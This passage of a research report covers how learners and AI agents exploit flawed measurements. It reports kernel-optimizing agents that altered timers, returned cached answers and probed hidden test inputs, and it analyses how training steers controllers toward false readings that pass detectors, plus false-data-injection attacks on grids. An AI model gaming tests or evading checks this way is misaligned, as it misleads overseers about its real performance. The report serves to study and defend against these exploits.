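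The 134 submissions that altered the timing functions tampered with the clock. Those that used another queue didn't change the clock, but exploited a gap in what it measured. This was also tampering in a broad sense, since the clock would have timed an ordinary kernel correctly. Fixing the first problem requires a clock that the submitted code can't change, while fixing the second requires one that keeps running until all the work is done.

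The measured times were accurate in more than half of the rejected submissions. A kernel that copies a stored answer or calculates with fewer digits does finish quickly. As with the boat that circled the lagoon, the measurement is accurate but rewards something the designers didn't want.

A physical bound can catch any of these exploits, but only when the reported time falls below the hardware's limit. Suppose an honest kernel takes 0.9 milliseconds and the limit is 0.3. Moving half of its work outside the timed interval gives a reading of 0.45 milliseconds, which falsely doubles the speed but is still physically possible. The reading becomes impossible only when more than two-thirds of the time is missing. An altered clock can also earn a reward by reporting a plausible time. Lin and colleagues therefore check before and after each run that the timing functions are unchanged, and they don't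 allow extra queues.

Whether a kernel that copies a stored answer reports an impossible speed depends on the task. If the kernel should read 0.5 gigabytes and write 0.5, the copy moves just as much data, so it doesn't break the memory limit. If the kernel should read 0.9 gigabytes and write 0.1, the copy moves only 0.2 and can finish faster than the hardware could move the full gigabyte. Changing the inputs between runs is a more reliable test, because the stored answer will then be wrong.

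GPUs calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so a minimum runtime worked out for 32-bit arithmetic might flag a kernel that switches to 16-bit. But lower precision is sometimes a sensible choice, and SOL-ExecBench permits it when the inputs and outputs keep their required format and the results stay within tight tolerances. A tester who permits it must use the lower minimum runtime for 16-bit arithmetic. The kernel doesn't break that limit, so its accuracy needs a separate check.

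### How rarely the limit catches an exploit

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models 59 of the KernelBench tasks, with 40 attempts at each, and then ran several checks on the results. One check flagged any time more than 10% below the shortest time physically possible on the hardware. In another, a language model compared the code with a description of the work the kernel should do. A third flagged submissions that only called existing library routines.

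Checking speeds against the hardware limit rarely exposed gaming, because most of the kernels that gamed the test were still too slow to exceed it. Across the 59 tasks, programs running at the limit would average 7.46 times the speed of the reference programs. The strongest model, GPT-5.2, working in a compact notation for describing kernels, had an average speedup of 2.85 after filtering and would have had 5.34 without it. Even the inflated average was well below the physical limit, so comparing only those two figures would not have revealed a problem.

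The factor of 1.9 comes from one of the worst setups. When the researchers also guided the same model with estimates of how far each kernel was from the limit, filtering lowered the average speedup less, from 3.57 to 2.79. Some of the excluded speedups were also real. Counting excluded results would have raised GPT-5-mini's speedup in one setup from 1.27 to 2.28, mainly because of submissions that called library routines. These did the required work and gave correct answers in the time reported, but Hari and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to test whether the models could write new kernels.

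GPT-5.2 often produced kernels that ignored their input and returned an answer prepared in advance. The reviewing model flagged between 104 and 139 such attempts in each of its setups, but few from the weaker models. This fits the finding from the traffic simulation that more capable learners can find exploits that others miss. The evidence is limited because it covers three models from one company and relies on another language model's judgement. Some of the reviewer's other flags were debatable, and the researchers note that one kind of shortcut it rejected would be acceptable in certain applications.

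Once an attempt had exploited a flaw in the test, later attempts tended to do the same, because the agents kept building on their earlier programs. The models' weights never changed, so an agent can come to depend on a measurement flaw without reinforcement learning, as long as it keeps the versions that score best.

Explicit instructions had mixed results. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini not to game the test or rely entirely on library routines, library-only attempts in one setup fell from 345 to 51, but gaming rose from 50 to 95. In another setup, gaming fell from 35 to 19.

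### When an enormous speedup is real

A tester might instead reject any speedup that looks too large, but speedups achieved without cheating can also be large. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), Luo, Li and colleagues report that agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes showed speedups of more than 1,000x in early runs on one task. The test reused the same memory locations for its inputs, and the agents exploited this by storing an answer and returning it on later runs. After the researchers banned such shortcuts, the final kernel for that task had a speedup of about 93x.

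On another task, however, the accepted speedup was 1,101-fold. The kernel had to pick the 2,048 highest-scoring entries from a list. In 69 of the 128 test cases, no list had more than 2,048 entries, so every entry qualified and none needed scoring. The reference program scored them anyway. No person reviewed the new kernel's code, but its speedup has an ordinary explanation, unlike the false speedup on the other task.

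A speedup depends on how inefficient the reference program is. A physical limit on the running time avoids this problem, but only if the tester calculates it from the work the task requires, not the work the reference does. One CUDA-L1 task multiplies a matrix by another that contains only zeros off its diagonal. With matrices of 4,000 rows and columns, the reference method needs 64 billion multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. Multiplying each row by the corresponding diagonal entry needs only 16 million. The trained model found this method, which ran 64 times as fast. A limit based on the 64 billion multiplications could reject a legitimate kernel.

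Hari and colleagues found a more extreme case, a KernelBench task whose result is zero for every input. A kernel that just writes zeros is correct and skips nearly all the calculation in the task's description. They dropped the task because it couldn't test what they wanted to measure. An impossibly short time therefore means that either the clock is wrong or the program did less work than the tester assumed. Someone has to read the code to find out which, and whether the missing work was necessary.

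### What inspection found

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) is designed to close such loopholes in advance. It has 722 kernels for CPUs and GPUs. A separate program, the judge, times each submission on secret inputs and reports only the speedup to the agent.

The judge's checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, or 0.5%, for manual inspection. The paper describes examples of what agents tried but doesn't report how many of the 54 were exploits rather than false alarms.

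Two programs ran their calculations on a GPU during a test of the main processor. They did the work, and the timing was accurate. The GPU and main processor share memory on this machine, so a limit based on memory bandwidth couldn't have told them apart. A check on which device was in use caught both programs.

One agent tried to learn hidden properties of the test inputs by submitting programs that paused for longer or shorter depending on those properties, so that the reported speedup would reveal them. The attempt gained nothing, because the final grade used different hidden inputs, and the agent's last program was about as fast as the reference.

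Budanaz and colleagues also weakened the rules to see whether their precautions were necessary. When the inputs stayed the same between runs, one program scored a speedup of 5,309 by storing its result. With new inputs its speedup was 20, so the loophole had inflated its score about 265 times. This is an unusually clean measurement of a false reward because the same program ran under both conditions.

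The benchmark's physical check flags a time as suspect only if the data would have had to move at more than twice the memory's peak bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second. Moving 1 gigabyte at that bandwidth takes 0.19 milliseconds, but the check flags only times below 0.094 milliseconds. With the 10% margin that Hari and colleagues used, it would flag times below 0.17 milliseconds. The wider margin avoids false alarms when some of the data is already on the chip, but it lets more false readings through.

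The 0.5% here counts suspicious programs sent to a person for inspection, while the 14.5% in SOL-ExecBench counts rejections, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The models and tasks also differed, and HPCAgent-Bench had removed several opportunities to cheat before the agents began. The lower figure may therefore be due more to better defences than to models cheating less.

### From processors to power plants

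Few physical instruments have limits as exact as these. A processor's bandwidth is published, and the tester can lock its frequency, clear its memory and rerun the same program with new inputs. A solar panel's limit varies with the sunlight, which has to be measured by another instrument whose readings may be wrong. The limit on power flowing through a network depends on connections and losses that the operator may know only roughly. Operators also can't recreate a past afternoon's conditions to check whether a plant would produce the same amount again.

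Even with the advantages of the computing case, checking against the physical limit caught few exploits in the study by Hari and colleagues. Legitimate kernels usually ran much slower than the limit, so an exploit could report a large false speedup without exceeding it. Similarly, when a solar plant's panels are dirty or partly shaded, a false reading can overstate their output without exceeding the physical limit.

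The measurement fixes apply to power plants better than the limit does. A plant's controller should not be able to change the meter that determines its payment, just as a kernel should not be able to change its timer. Checking the answers is harder to apply. A tester can compare a kernel's output with a known correct result, but to check whether the reported energy existed, a market operator needs a second measurement of the same delivery from an instrument the learner can't influence.

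## Sensor-settled payments and deployed controllers in the real world

Bets on the weather usually pay out on one official reading that both sides agree to use in advance, with no second measurement to check it against. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities bet on the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed from government records. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify those records. One syndicate in Albany sold 20,000 tickets a day for a lottery based on temperature data and reportedly made $2,300 a day.

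A suspected case in Paris in April 2026 involves an automatic station, so there was no official to bribe. People are suspected, as they were with the Spanish solar plants, and no published account mentions a learning program.

### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket is an online prediction market where users trade contracts on future events, such as the highest temperature in a city on a given day. The company says it takes no side in these trades, so winners' money comes from the users who bet against them. For Paris temperatures, it relied on a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport (Mealha, 2026, *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*). The sensor belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service.

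On 6 April, after an afternoon that averaged about 18 °C, the reading suddenly rose by about 4 °C at around 7 p.m. and then fell back. Something similar happened on the evening of 15 April. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station's reading reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, dropped to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity fell abruptly at about the same time. On both days, the evening spike became the day's official maximum.

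Several Polymarket users made money from this. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) and DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describe the following bets.

| Date | Bet on the day's maximum | Stake | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 21 °C | $735 | Won nearly $14,000 | DL News |
| 6 April | Not 18 °C | Not given | Won $2,200 | DL News |
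| 15 April | Above 18 °C | $119 | $21,398 profit | NPR |
| 15 April | 22 °C | $500 | Returned more than $3,000 | DL News |

The $119 bet returned about 181 times its stake, so the odds implied a roughly 0.6% chance of winning. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual bet, according to an analysis that NPR cites. The trader later deleted the account. These details look suspicious, but they don't show that this trader, or any of the others, touched the sensor.

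Press accounts disagree on some facts. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, give the peak on 6 April as 22 °C, but DL News reports that the winning bet was on 21 °C. Insurance Journal says the large bet on 15 April was that the maximum would not be 18 °C, whereas Kennedy and colleagues say a $20,000 win that day came from a bet on exactly 22 °C. Mealha dates the second spike to 19 April, the day Polymarket stopped using the sensor, and reports a profit of almost €30,000 from the first spike, but Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* gives €29,069 as the total winnings from both days.

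### Why twelve minutes was enough

The contracts paid out based on the day's maximum temperature, which a single brief error can determine. A sensor that reads 5 °C too high for 12 minutes raises the day's average by only about 0.04 °C. On 15 April, the evening spike raised the maximum by 3.1 °C, from 18.8 to 21.9 °C.

The contracts also paid all or nothing, so a change of a few degrees turned a nearly worthless bet into a winning one. The odds were long because the day seemed to be over. The size of the error mattered less than the payment rule. A contract that paid a little more for each degree of average temperature would have given people far less reason to interfere with the sensor.

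Pilots and air traffic controllers also rely on the station's data for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, so a false reading that pays a trader could mislead them too. Insurance Journal quotes a meteorologist, Ruben Hallali, who warned that errors in the data can be dangerous.

### How people noticed

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both spikes to Météo-France. Polymarket traders also questioned the results on a French weather forum. Those who had bet on 18 °C had lost money. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day attracted more than double the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract that month.

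Hallali also reported the anomaly. His company certifies weather data for parametric insurance, which pays out when a reading crosses an agreed threshold and requires no proof of loss. Some of its clients depend on the airport station, so he was already watching the sensor for them.

None of the readings was physically impossible. Paris can reach 22 °C in April, and a rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes averages 0.4 °C a minute, well within the limit of 3 °C a minute in the weather-station guidelines described earlier. The spikes looked false because neighbouring stations recorded nothing similar. DL News quotes Hallali as saying that he had not seen the weather do this on its own in 15 years of operational meteorology.

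The fall in humidity is not conclusive. Heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding water lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%, because warm air can hold more water vapour. A similar drop would be expected if something had warmed the air around the instruments. The drop counts against a simple electrical fault in the thermometer, but a check that compared temperature with humidity would have found them consistent.

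If someone did heat the air by the station, the thermometer may have measured that air correctly, and the error would be in treating it as representative of the airport. Sealing the electronics or encrypting the data link would not have prevented that error.

### The complaint and the criminal inquiry

Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data-processing system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on the sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but it has not said what those findings were.

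Weather enthusiasts and traders speculated online that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter to heat the sensor. Travel Extra's headline attributes the hairdryer theory to Météo-France, but the agency's statement in the article doesn't mention a hairdryer. In the same article, Sébastien Brana of Infoclimat attributes the aberrant readings to work done on the station's shelter the day before. He doesn't say who did the work or why, so he could mean either maintenance or interference. Maintenance might explain the readings, but then the timing of the bets would be a coincidence.

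On 4 May, the cybercrime unit of the Paris public prosecutor's office opened an investigation and assigned it to OFAC, the French police office for combating cybercrime. The gambling regulator ANJ gives this date in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), which says only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and mentions no suspect, arrest or charge. The tampering therefore remains a suspicion, but the weather service took it seriously enough to report it to the police.

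Mealha reports that Polymarket neither cancelled the contracts nor refunded the bets, although it had previously suspended the settlement of disputed bets. On 19 April it switched from the suspect sensor to one at Paris-Le Bourget airport, but payouts still depended on a single sensor.

### Why France blocked the site

On 16 July 2026, ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website. The regulator linked the decision to the sensor case, but its broader legal argument was that prediction markets are illegal gambling in France and that the site advertised this gambling by displaying live odds. It had been dealing with the company since November 2024, long before the temperature spikes.

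ANJ cited the weather bets as an example of wagers that appeared to be rigged. It also said the case had revealed that Polymarket didn't verify the identity of its French and European users. This makes an investigation harder, since a bettor can open an account, win and disappear. Reuters described the regulator's concern somewhat differently. In *France blocks access to Polymarket website*, Kar-Gupta (2026) wrote that people may have used insider information for weather bets and didn't mention hacked sensors. Using inside information differs from hacking a sensor because the trader profits from a reading without falsifying it.

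On 22 July, Polymarket (2026) responded that it had blocked trading from France since November 2024 and had left the site open there only as a source of information. ANJ had said that users got around this restriction. Polymarket also said it was talking with the cybercrime prosecutors. On 21 August, Polymarket (2026) announced that it had filed a petition challenging the block on its website. That dispute is about access to the site, so its outcome won't establish what happened to the sensor.

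### When the meter is right and the payment is wrong

The Spanish solar payments described at the start of this report went wrong for a different reason. The records showed solar energy at night, which was visible only because someone had added up the output by time of day. If every plant had reported only a monthly total, the same energy would have looked normal.

In demand response, a payment can be wrong even when every reading and timestamp is correct. A grid operator pays customers to use less electricity when supply is short:

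payment = price × (baseline − metered use)

The baseline is an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used, often based on its consumption on earlier days. Suppose a factory normally uses 10 megawatt-hours an hour. While the operator is collecting data for the baseline, the factory raises its use to 14, perhaps by switching off its own generator and buying from the grid. When the operator later calls for a reduction, the factory returns to its normal 10 and receives payment for saving 4 megawatt-hours an hour.

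US regulators have brought enforcement cases over inflated baselines. No instrument can measure what a customer would have used in other circumstances, so a better meter would not solve the problem. Checking for physically impossible readings would not expose it either, because the factory really did use 14 megawatt-hours and then 10. An investigator would have to compare the baseline period with other records, such as the factory's production or its generator's output.

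A learner could develop the same behaviour without any notion of deceiving the operator. If it controlled the factory's consumption and its reward included the demand-response payment, raising use during the baseline period would be an investment in a larger payment later. The learner would resemble the simulated one that created a need for reactive power so that its generators could sell more.

The learner would need to plan far enough ahead to connect the two periods. If the baseline depended on the previous ten days, a learner that considered only the next hour would account for the cost of the extra electricity but not the later payment. The same short-sightedness kept approval-trained learners from crossing a room to move a block.

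### What a trading program could have learned from the Paris bets

A person who tampers with a sensor has to know which sensor settles the contract and what the contract pays. A trading program could profit from the tampering without knowing either or having access to the airport. If it received the station's live readings, it could exploit a spike it had no part in causing by buying the right contract before other traders reacted.

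Past payouts can also be used to train a betting program. Suppose a company trains one on the Paris contracts for April, and it tries staking $10 every evening against whatever maximum then seems certain. Assume it always gets the odds of the $119 bet. It stakes $300 over 30 evenings. The bet on 15 April alone returns about $1,808, so the strategy makes about $1,500 in profit even if all the others lose.

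The strategy would look excellent in training but would probably lose money afterwards, since Polymarket has changed sensors and nobody can count on another spike. The calculation also assumes that enough people would take the other side of such bets every night, which may not be true. The program could not detect that its best result came from a suspect reading, because Polymarket never reversed the payouts and they appear in the historical record as ordinary wins.

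TradeTrap calculated returns from the true record, but in Paris the suspect reading determined the payment. To protect a learner from that reading, a designer would first have to know that something was wrong with the two days, then remove them from the training data or recalculate their results from another station's readings.

Two spikes in a month are also a small sample. A learner that accounted for sample size might give little weight to a single enormous win, while one that favoured the strategy with the highest average return would still count it in full. The Paris case can't show which kind would be more common among real trading programs.

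### Controllers that run buildings and data centres

Reinforcement learners also control physical equipment. DeepMind, for example, has used them to run commercial cooling systems. The reward for such a controller has to come from instruments, and a small, steady error in one instrument can make a worse way of running the system look better.

A cooling plant chills water and pumps it round a building, where it absorbs heat and returns warmer. The operator can calculate the cooling delivered from the flow of water and its rise in temperature:

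cooling = flow × 4.19 × (return temperature − supply temperature)

With flow in kilograms per second, the result is in kilowatts. If 10 kilograms of water flow each second and warm by 5 °C, the plant delivers about 210 kilowatts of cooling. If its chiller and pumps use 40 kilowatts of electricity, its efficiency is 210/40, or about 5.2.

Now suppose the supply sensor reads 1 °C too low, so the water seems to warm by 6 °C. The calculated cooling rises to 251 kilowatts and the efficiency to 6.3. A controller rewarded for efficiency can increase this false gain by pumping more water. If it doubles the flow, the water really warms by 2.5 °C, but the instruments show 3.5 °C.

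| | Normal flow | Double flow |
|---|---|---|
| True cooling | 210 kW | 210 kW |
| Calculated cooling | 251 kW | 293 kW |
| Electricity used | 40 kW | 45 kW |
| True efficiency | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Calculated efficiency | 6.3 | 6.5 |

The example assumes that the extra pumping takes 5 kilowatts. The plant now wastes electricity, but the controller's reward has gone up. This is mainly exploiting, because the sensor would have been wrong whatever the controller did, although the controller's choice of flow determines how much the error raises the reward.

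The false efficiency would look physically possible. Thermodynamics limits how efficiently any machine can move heat from a cold place to a warm one. If this plant chills water to 7 °C and releases the heat at 30 °C, the limit is about 12, nearly twice the highest calculated figure in the table. An energy balance would be a better check. Almost all the electricity that computers in a data centre use turns into heat, so if they draw 210 kilowatts, the cooling system can't keep removing 293.

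A different reward would change which sensor's errors matter. If the designer rewarded low electricity use and penalised high room temperatures, the water sensor's error would no longer produce this false gain. But a room sensor that read too low would let the controller save electricity by leaving the room too warm.

It is hard to tell from published energy savings whether a deployed controller has profited in this way. If the operator calculates the savings from the same sensors as the reward, a false saving looks the same as a real one. To tell them apart, an outsider would need the raw readings, the reward formula and an independent measurement of the plant's performance. Even a technician who found the faulty supply sensor would probably recalibrate it as routine maintenance, and might never learn that the controller had doubled the flow because of it. A lack of public reports would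 therefore be weak evidence that such cases don't occur.

The Paris bets and the inflated baselines show that real payments can depend on a single instrument or an estimate that someone can influence, and that the gains can be large enough to tempt people. They provide little evidence of how often a learner would find such a weakness. A person can look for one by reading the contract, but a controller has to come across it while trying out actions. Operators of expensive equipment also have good reason to restrict what a controller tries. Estimating how often controllers find these weaknesses would require records from many of them, including those that never found anything to exploit.

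## How well physical checks catch false readings

The suspect temperatures at the Paris airport were all physically possible, and people doubted them largely because nearby stations had recorded nothing similar. The simplest check is a limit on what a single instrument may report, but it misses any false reading below the limit. Comparing several instruments catches more, unless the same error affects all of them.

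### A limit for one set of panels

The bound on solar output depends on the sunlight and on the panels' area, efficiency and temperature. In the earlier example, it was 3.2 kilowatts for 20 square metres of panels at the reference temperature. Panels lose efficiency as they heat up. If they lose 0.4% per degree and are 20 °C above the reference temperature, the bound falls by 8%, to 2.94 kilowatts.

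The figures behind the bound are approximate, so rejecting everything above 2.94 kilowatts would reject some honest reports. In SolarChain, Ou and colleagues allow an extra 3% plus 25 watts, which would let these panels report up to 3.06 kilowatts. At night, when the bound is zero, the limit is 25 watts.

A false reading can add at most the difference between this limit and the true output. That is about 2 kilowatts if dirt has cut the panels' output to 1 kilowatt, but only 25 watts at midnight. The check is therefore strictest in the dark and weakest when the panels perform badly in full sun.

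A sunlight sensor that reads 10% too high raises the limit by about 10%. SolarChain uses citywide weather data, so a cloud over one roof does not lower that roof's limit.

### Comparing a sensor with its neighbours and its past

If haze has cut readings from all the other roofs in a district to about 60% of their bounds, a reading of 98% from one roof looks suspicious even though it is possible. Ou and colleagues built this comparison into a more elaborate detector, the adaptive verifier. In daylight, it checks for panels whose share of their bound differs from the city's median by more than 32 percentage points.

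A tree or a small cloud can cause the same difference, so the verifier needs a second sign, such as a sudden change from the same panel's earlier reports, before it rejects a report on these grounds. The verifier also averages over a longer period to find a meter that has drifted slowly.

Both comparisons miss some false readings. If a meter has been wrong since installation, its latest reading will look normal beside the earlier ones. The neighbour comparison adds little against inflated reports when the neighbours are all producing close to their bounds, as honest panels do in this benchmark. A report would then have to reach about 130% of its bound to stand out, and the bound check would already have caught it.

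The common "three-sigma" rule is a statistical test that uses no physics. It flags values more than three standard deviations from the average, but a large false value can go undetected because it inflates the standard deviation. Suppose nine panels report between 2.8 and 3.2 kilowatts, with an average of 3, and a tenth reports 9. The average rises to 3.6 and the standard deviation to 1.9, so the rule accepts anything up to 9.3, including the 9.

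Tests based on medians avoid this. The median of the ten reports is still 3, and the typical distance from it, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 0.1. The false report is 60 MADs from the median.

### How the solar detectors scored

Ou and colleagues tested their detectors on the same 36,000 simulated reports that SolarChain-Eval later used, including the 1,800 forgeries. Precision is the share of rejected reports that really were forged, and recall is the share of forged reports that the detector rejected. F1 combines the two:

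F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This measure equals 1 only if a detector catches every forgery and rejects nothing else. The last two columns of the table give approximate numbers of reports, calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Forgeries missed | Honest reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma rule | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.868 | 421 | 0 |
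| Physical bound | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.926 | 248 | 0 |
| Adaptive verifier | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0 | 44 |
| Median-based test (IQR/MAD) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

The plain statistical test did best. Ou and colleagues warn that scripted forgeries can be unusually easy to separate from honest data, and their simulation had no shading, equipment outages or clock errors, which can make honest reports look odd. They argue for the adaptive verifier because it gives a physical reason for each rejection, which would help in a dispute over payment.

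Precision also depends on how common forgeries are, and they made up 5% of this data. If only 18 of the 36,000 reports had been forged, the adaptive verifier would still have rejected about 46 honest ones at the same error rate, so fewer than a third of its rejections would have been correct.

The researchers also ran the adaptive verifier on ten further kinds of forgery, and the results were much more uneven.

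| Kind of forgery | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Output at night | 100% |
| Output that disagrees with neighbours | 100% |
| Output above the bound | 98.4% |
| Intermittent bursts | 89.7% |
| Slow sensor drift | 86.4% |
| Replayed old data | 65.4% |
| Output close to the bound | 0% |
| Other fraud within the bound | 0% |
| Falsified weather data | 0% |
| Coordinated reports close to the bound | 0% |

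The verifier failed completely when a report was close enough to the bound to fall within the margin for error, when false weather data raised the bound itself, and when several neighbouring panels overstated their output together, so that comparing them revealed nothing unusual. Since the verifier caught every forgery in the first comparison, the original 1,800 must have included few, if any, of these cases.

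A tighter margin helps catch only some false readings. When Ou and colleagues removed the 3% allowance, the check caught 57% of the forgeries close to the bound but rejected 0.8% of honest reports, or roughly 270 a month in a data set of this size. With an allowance of 0.5%, it caught 42% of those forgeries and rejected 0.3% of honest reports. No margin would catch the dirty panels that produce 1 kilowatt but report 2.5.

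### Readings that have to add up

Power grids have a stronger check because the flows in a network constrain one another. Kurt, Ogundijo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid* that operators usually install more meters than there are unknown quantities so that they can average out noise. The spare measurements also let operators spot bad readings.

Suppose two lines carry power into a junction and one carries it out. The meters on the incoming lines read 60 and 40 megawatts, and the outgoing meter reads 106. The junction can't create power, so the outgoing reading should be 100, and at least one meter is wrong.

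The operator looks for the set of balanced flows that fits the readings best, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences. Here the answer is 62 and 42 coming in and 104 going out. Each reading differs from its estimate by 2 megawatts, and these leftover differences are the residuals. In general, if y is the list of readings, x̂ the estimated state of the grid and H the matrix that converts a state into the readings it should produce, the test is

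‖y − H x̂‖² > τ

where the left side is the sum of the squared residuals and τ is a threshold. In the example the sum is 12. If each meter is normally accurate to about 1 megawatt, a sum that large would be rare, so the operator would flag the readings.

The three residuals are equal in size, so they don't show which meter is wrong. A second meter on the outgoing line solves this. If it reads 100, the best estimates become 61.2 and 41.2 in and 102.4 out, and the largest residual, 3.6, is at the meter that reads 106. Leaving out that meter, and only that one, makes the remaining three agree exactly. The second meter is needed because of the 2q condition, under which correcting one bad source takes more than two views of the same quantity.

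A learner that profited from the faulty reading of 106 would lose that profit if the market paid according to the corrected estimate. The correction would be impossible with only the outgoing meter, and it would not affect the profit if the payment formula ignored the other three meters.

### Errors that fit the equations

The residual test measures only how far readings disagree with the grid's equations. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Reiter and Ning, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can introduce errors that the test does not detect. If the errors are consistent with the equations, the estimated state shifts to match them and the residuals do not change. To the operator, the forged readings look like ordinary readings from a grid in a different state.

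The test is still a good defence against a learner that exploits a single fault, because a broken meter is unlikely to produce errors that fit the equations by chance. It is much weaker against someone who can alter several readings together. Reda, Anwar and Mahmood (2021), in *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, point out that an attacker may be unable to reach some meters because of their location or because the operator has secured them. Choosing which meters to secure therefore matters more than slightly improving the threshold.

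Many tests also judge each set of readings alone, so they can't distinguish a moment of heavy noise from a lasting fault, as Kurt and colleagues note. For example, a meter might have a normal random error of 1 kilowatt and also read 1 kilowatt too high all the time. A single reading would seldom look unusual, but over 25 readings the random error in the average shrinks to 0.2 kilowatts, a fifth of the constant error. A learner rewarded every hour gains from the constant error every hour, so even a small one adds up.

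Waiting for 25 readings delays the alarm, so Kurt and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner to decide when to raise it. The learner receives a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and a penalty set by the designer for each step it waits after an attack has begun. They trained it on weak attacks, reasoning that an attacker limited to attacks too weak for it to detect can do little damage.

Even a correct alarm does not show whether the instrument or the equipment has changed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) treats the two as different changes to a network of causes and effects. For example, a rise in a solar plant's generation reading should also show up in the battery or the export meter if the plant is really producing more power, but not if only the generation meter is wrong. The method needs a diagram of what affects what, which an engineer can supply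 or an algorithm can estimate from data.

### In the reward, at the gate, or afterwards

An operator can use the same check in different places. A penalty in the training reward discourages the learner from relying on suspect readings, as the physics penalty did in SolarChain-Eval. A gate removes suspect readings before they reach the learner or affect the payment. An audit reviews actions after the learner has chosen them.

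| | Penalty in the reward | Gate before the data are used | Audit of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a caught reading | Lowers the learner's reward | Never enters the reward | A reviewer can block or reverse the action |
| Effect of a missed reading | Full reward | Full reward | The action stands |
| Cost of a false alarm | Discourages good behaviour | Withholds an honest payment | Uses reviewers' time or replaces a good action |
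| Time available for the check | Until the next training update | Until the data are needed | Minutes to months, if the action is reversible |

A gate, like the one in SolarChain, is the simplest choice where the evidence is clear. But it needs a rule for replacing rejected readings, and a learner can learn to profit from that rule too. If the system substitutes the last accepted value, a plant that reported 3 kilowatts before a cloud arrived and now produces 1 would earn more from a rejected report than from an accurate one. Replacing rejected values with zero avoids this problem in a market that pays for output, but not in one that charges for consumption.

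A gate can only use checks that finish before the equipment has to act. In their survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) give the example of a protective relay that has to act every 4 milliseconds. One way of authenticating a recording uses the hum of the power network, but it needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That is too slow for the relay, though an operator could still use it to check a command or a new sensor. They argue that detectors alone should not make the decisions in safety-critical equipment.

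Designers can also give the learner the check's result as an observation. In *Smart Grid Security*, Maiti and Dey (2024) did this for a learner that defends a grid by disconnecting loads or generators. The learner receives the residuals from detectors that track 19 quantities in each generator. This helps only when the reward gives the learner a reason to use the result. The reward did so here, but SolarChain-Eval's reward did not without the penalty.

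Audits have the advantage that they need not affect training, but their weak point is the reviewer. The language-model auditor in SolarChain-Eval rewrote nearly every action it examined, with little effect on forged energy. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from the AI evaluation organization METR, can be used to measure how accurate such reviewers are. It contains 10,919 labelled records of AI agents working on software and research tasks, covering 21 models and 403 tasks. METR has published 7,179 of the records.

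NIST, the US standards agency, found it useful to start with automated reviewers that flag too many cases and have people remove the false alarms, because people never see the cases the reviewers miss. It also recommends combining the results from several models. Both pieces of advice come from reviewing transcripts of software agents. A battery controller produces only a list of numbers, so an auditor would need the meter and weather data as well as the controller's actions.

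### What training does to an imperfect check

How much a missed reading matters depends on why the check missed it. Suppose each false reading is worth €5 and a check misses 13.8% of them at random. A learner that relies on false readings still earns an average of €0.69 per attempt, so the check reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the operator also deducts €0.80 for every rejected reading, the average falls to about zero, and any larger deduction makes relying on false readings unprofitable.

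Real checks miss some kinds of false readings more often than others. SolarChain's adaptive verifier caught every forgery at night and none of those close to the bound. A penalty for rejected readings, however large, has no effect on a learner that relies only on the kinds of false readings the check accepts.

Training can move a learner towards false readings that pass the check, even if it has no concept of a check. Early on, its actions may lead to a mixture of false readings. Those that the check rejects bring little or no reward, while the others earn full reward, so each update makes the actions behind the accepted readings more likely. The number of alarms falls as a result, and a supervisor who tracks only alarms may conclude that the problem is going away.

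A gate creates the same pressure, because only accepted readings earn reward. An audit can also bring it back if a company trains ten policies and deploys the one with the fewest findings, since that may be the policy whose behaviour the audit is worst at detecting.

In REALab, a learner trained against a tampering detector eventually moved the blocks without setting it off. That detector was a neural network that didn't rely on any physical law. SolarChain doesn't show whether learners can also evade physical bounds, because its forgeries followed fixed scripts and never adapted to the verifier. Results from the kernel-writing agents suggest that adaptation is often unnecessary, since most of their false speedups were below the hardware limit and would have passed a check against it.

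A power-grid experiment in *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a grid's residual test and a defence that keeps changing. The attacker's reward rose with the damage to the grid's estimated state and fell when the test detected the false data.

### Changing which sensor is which

ROAM protects readings from devices that measure voltage and current across a power grid. To inject errors that fit the grid's equations, an attacker has to know which data stream comes from which device. ROAM shuffles the labels every few seconds, so the errors tend to end up on the wrong sensors. There they no longer fit the equations, and the residual test can detect them.

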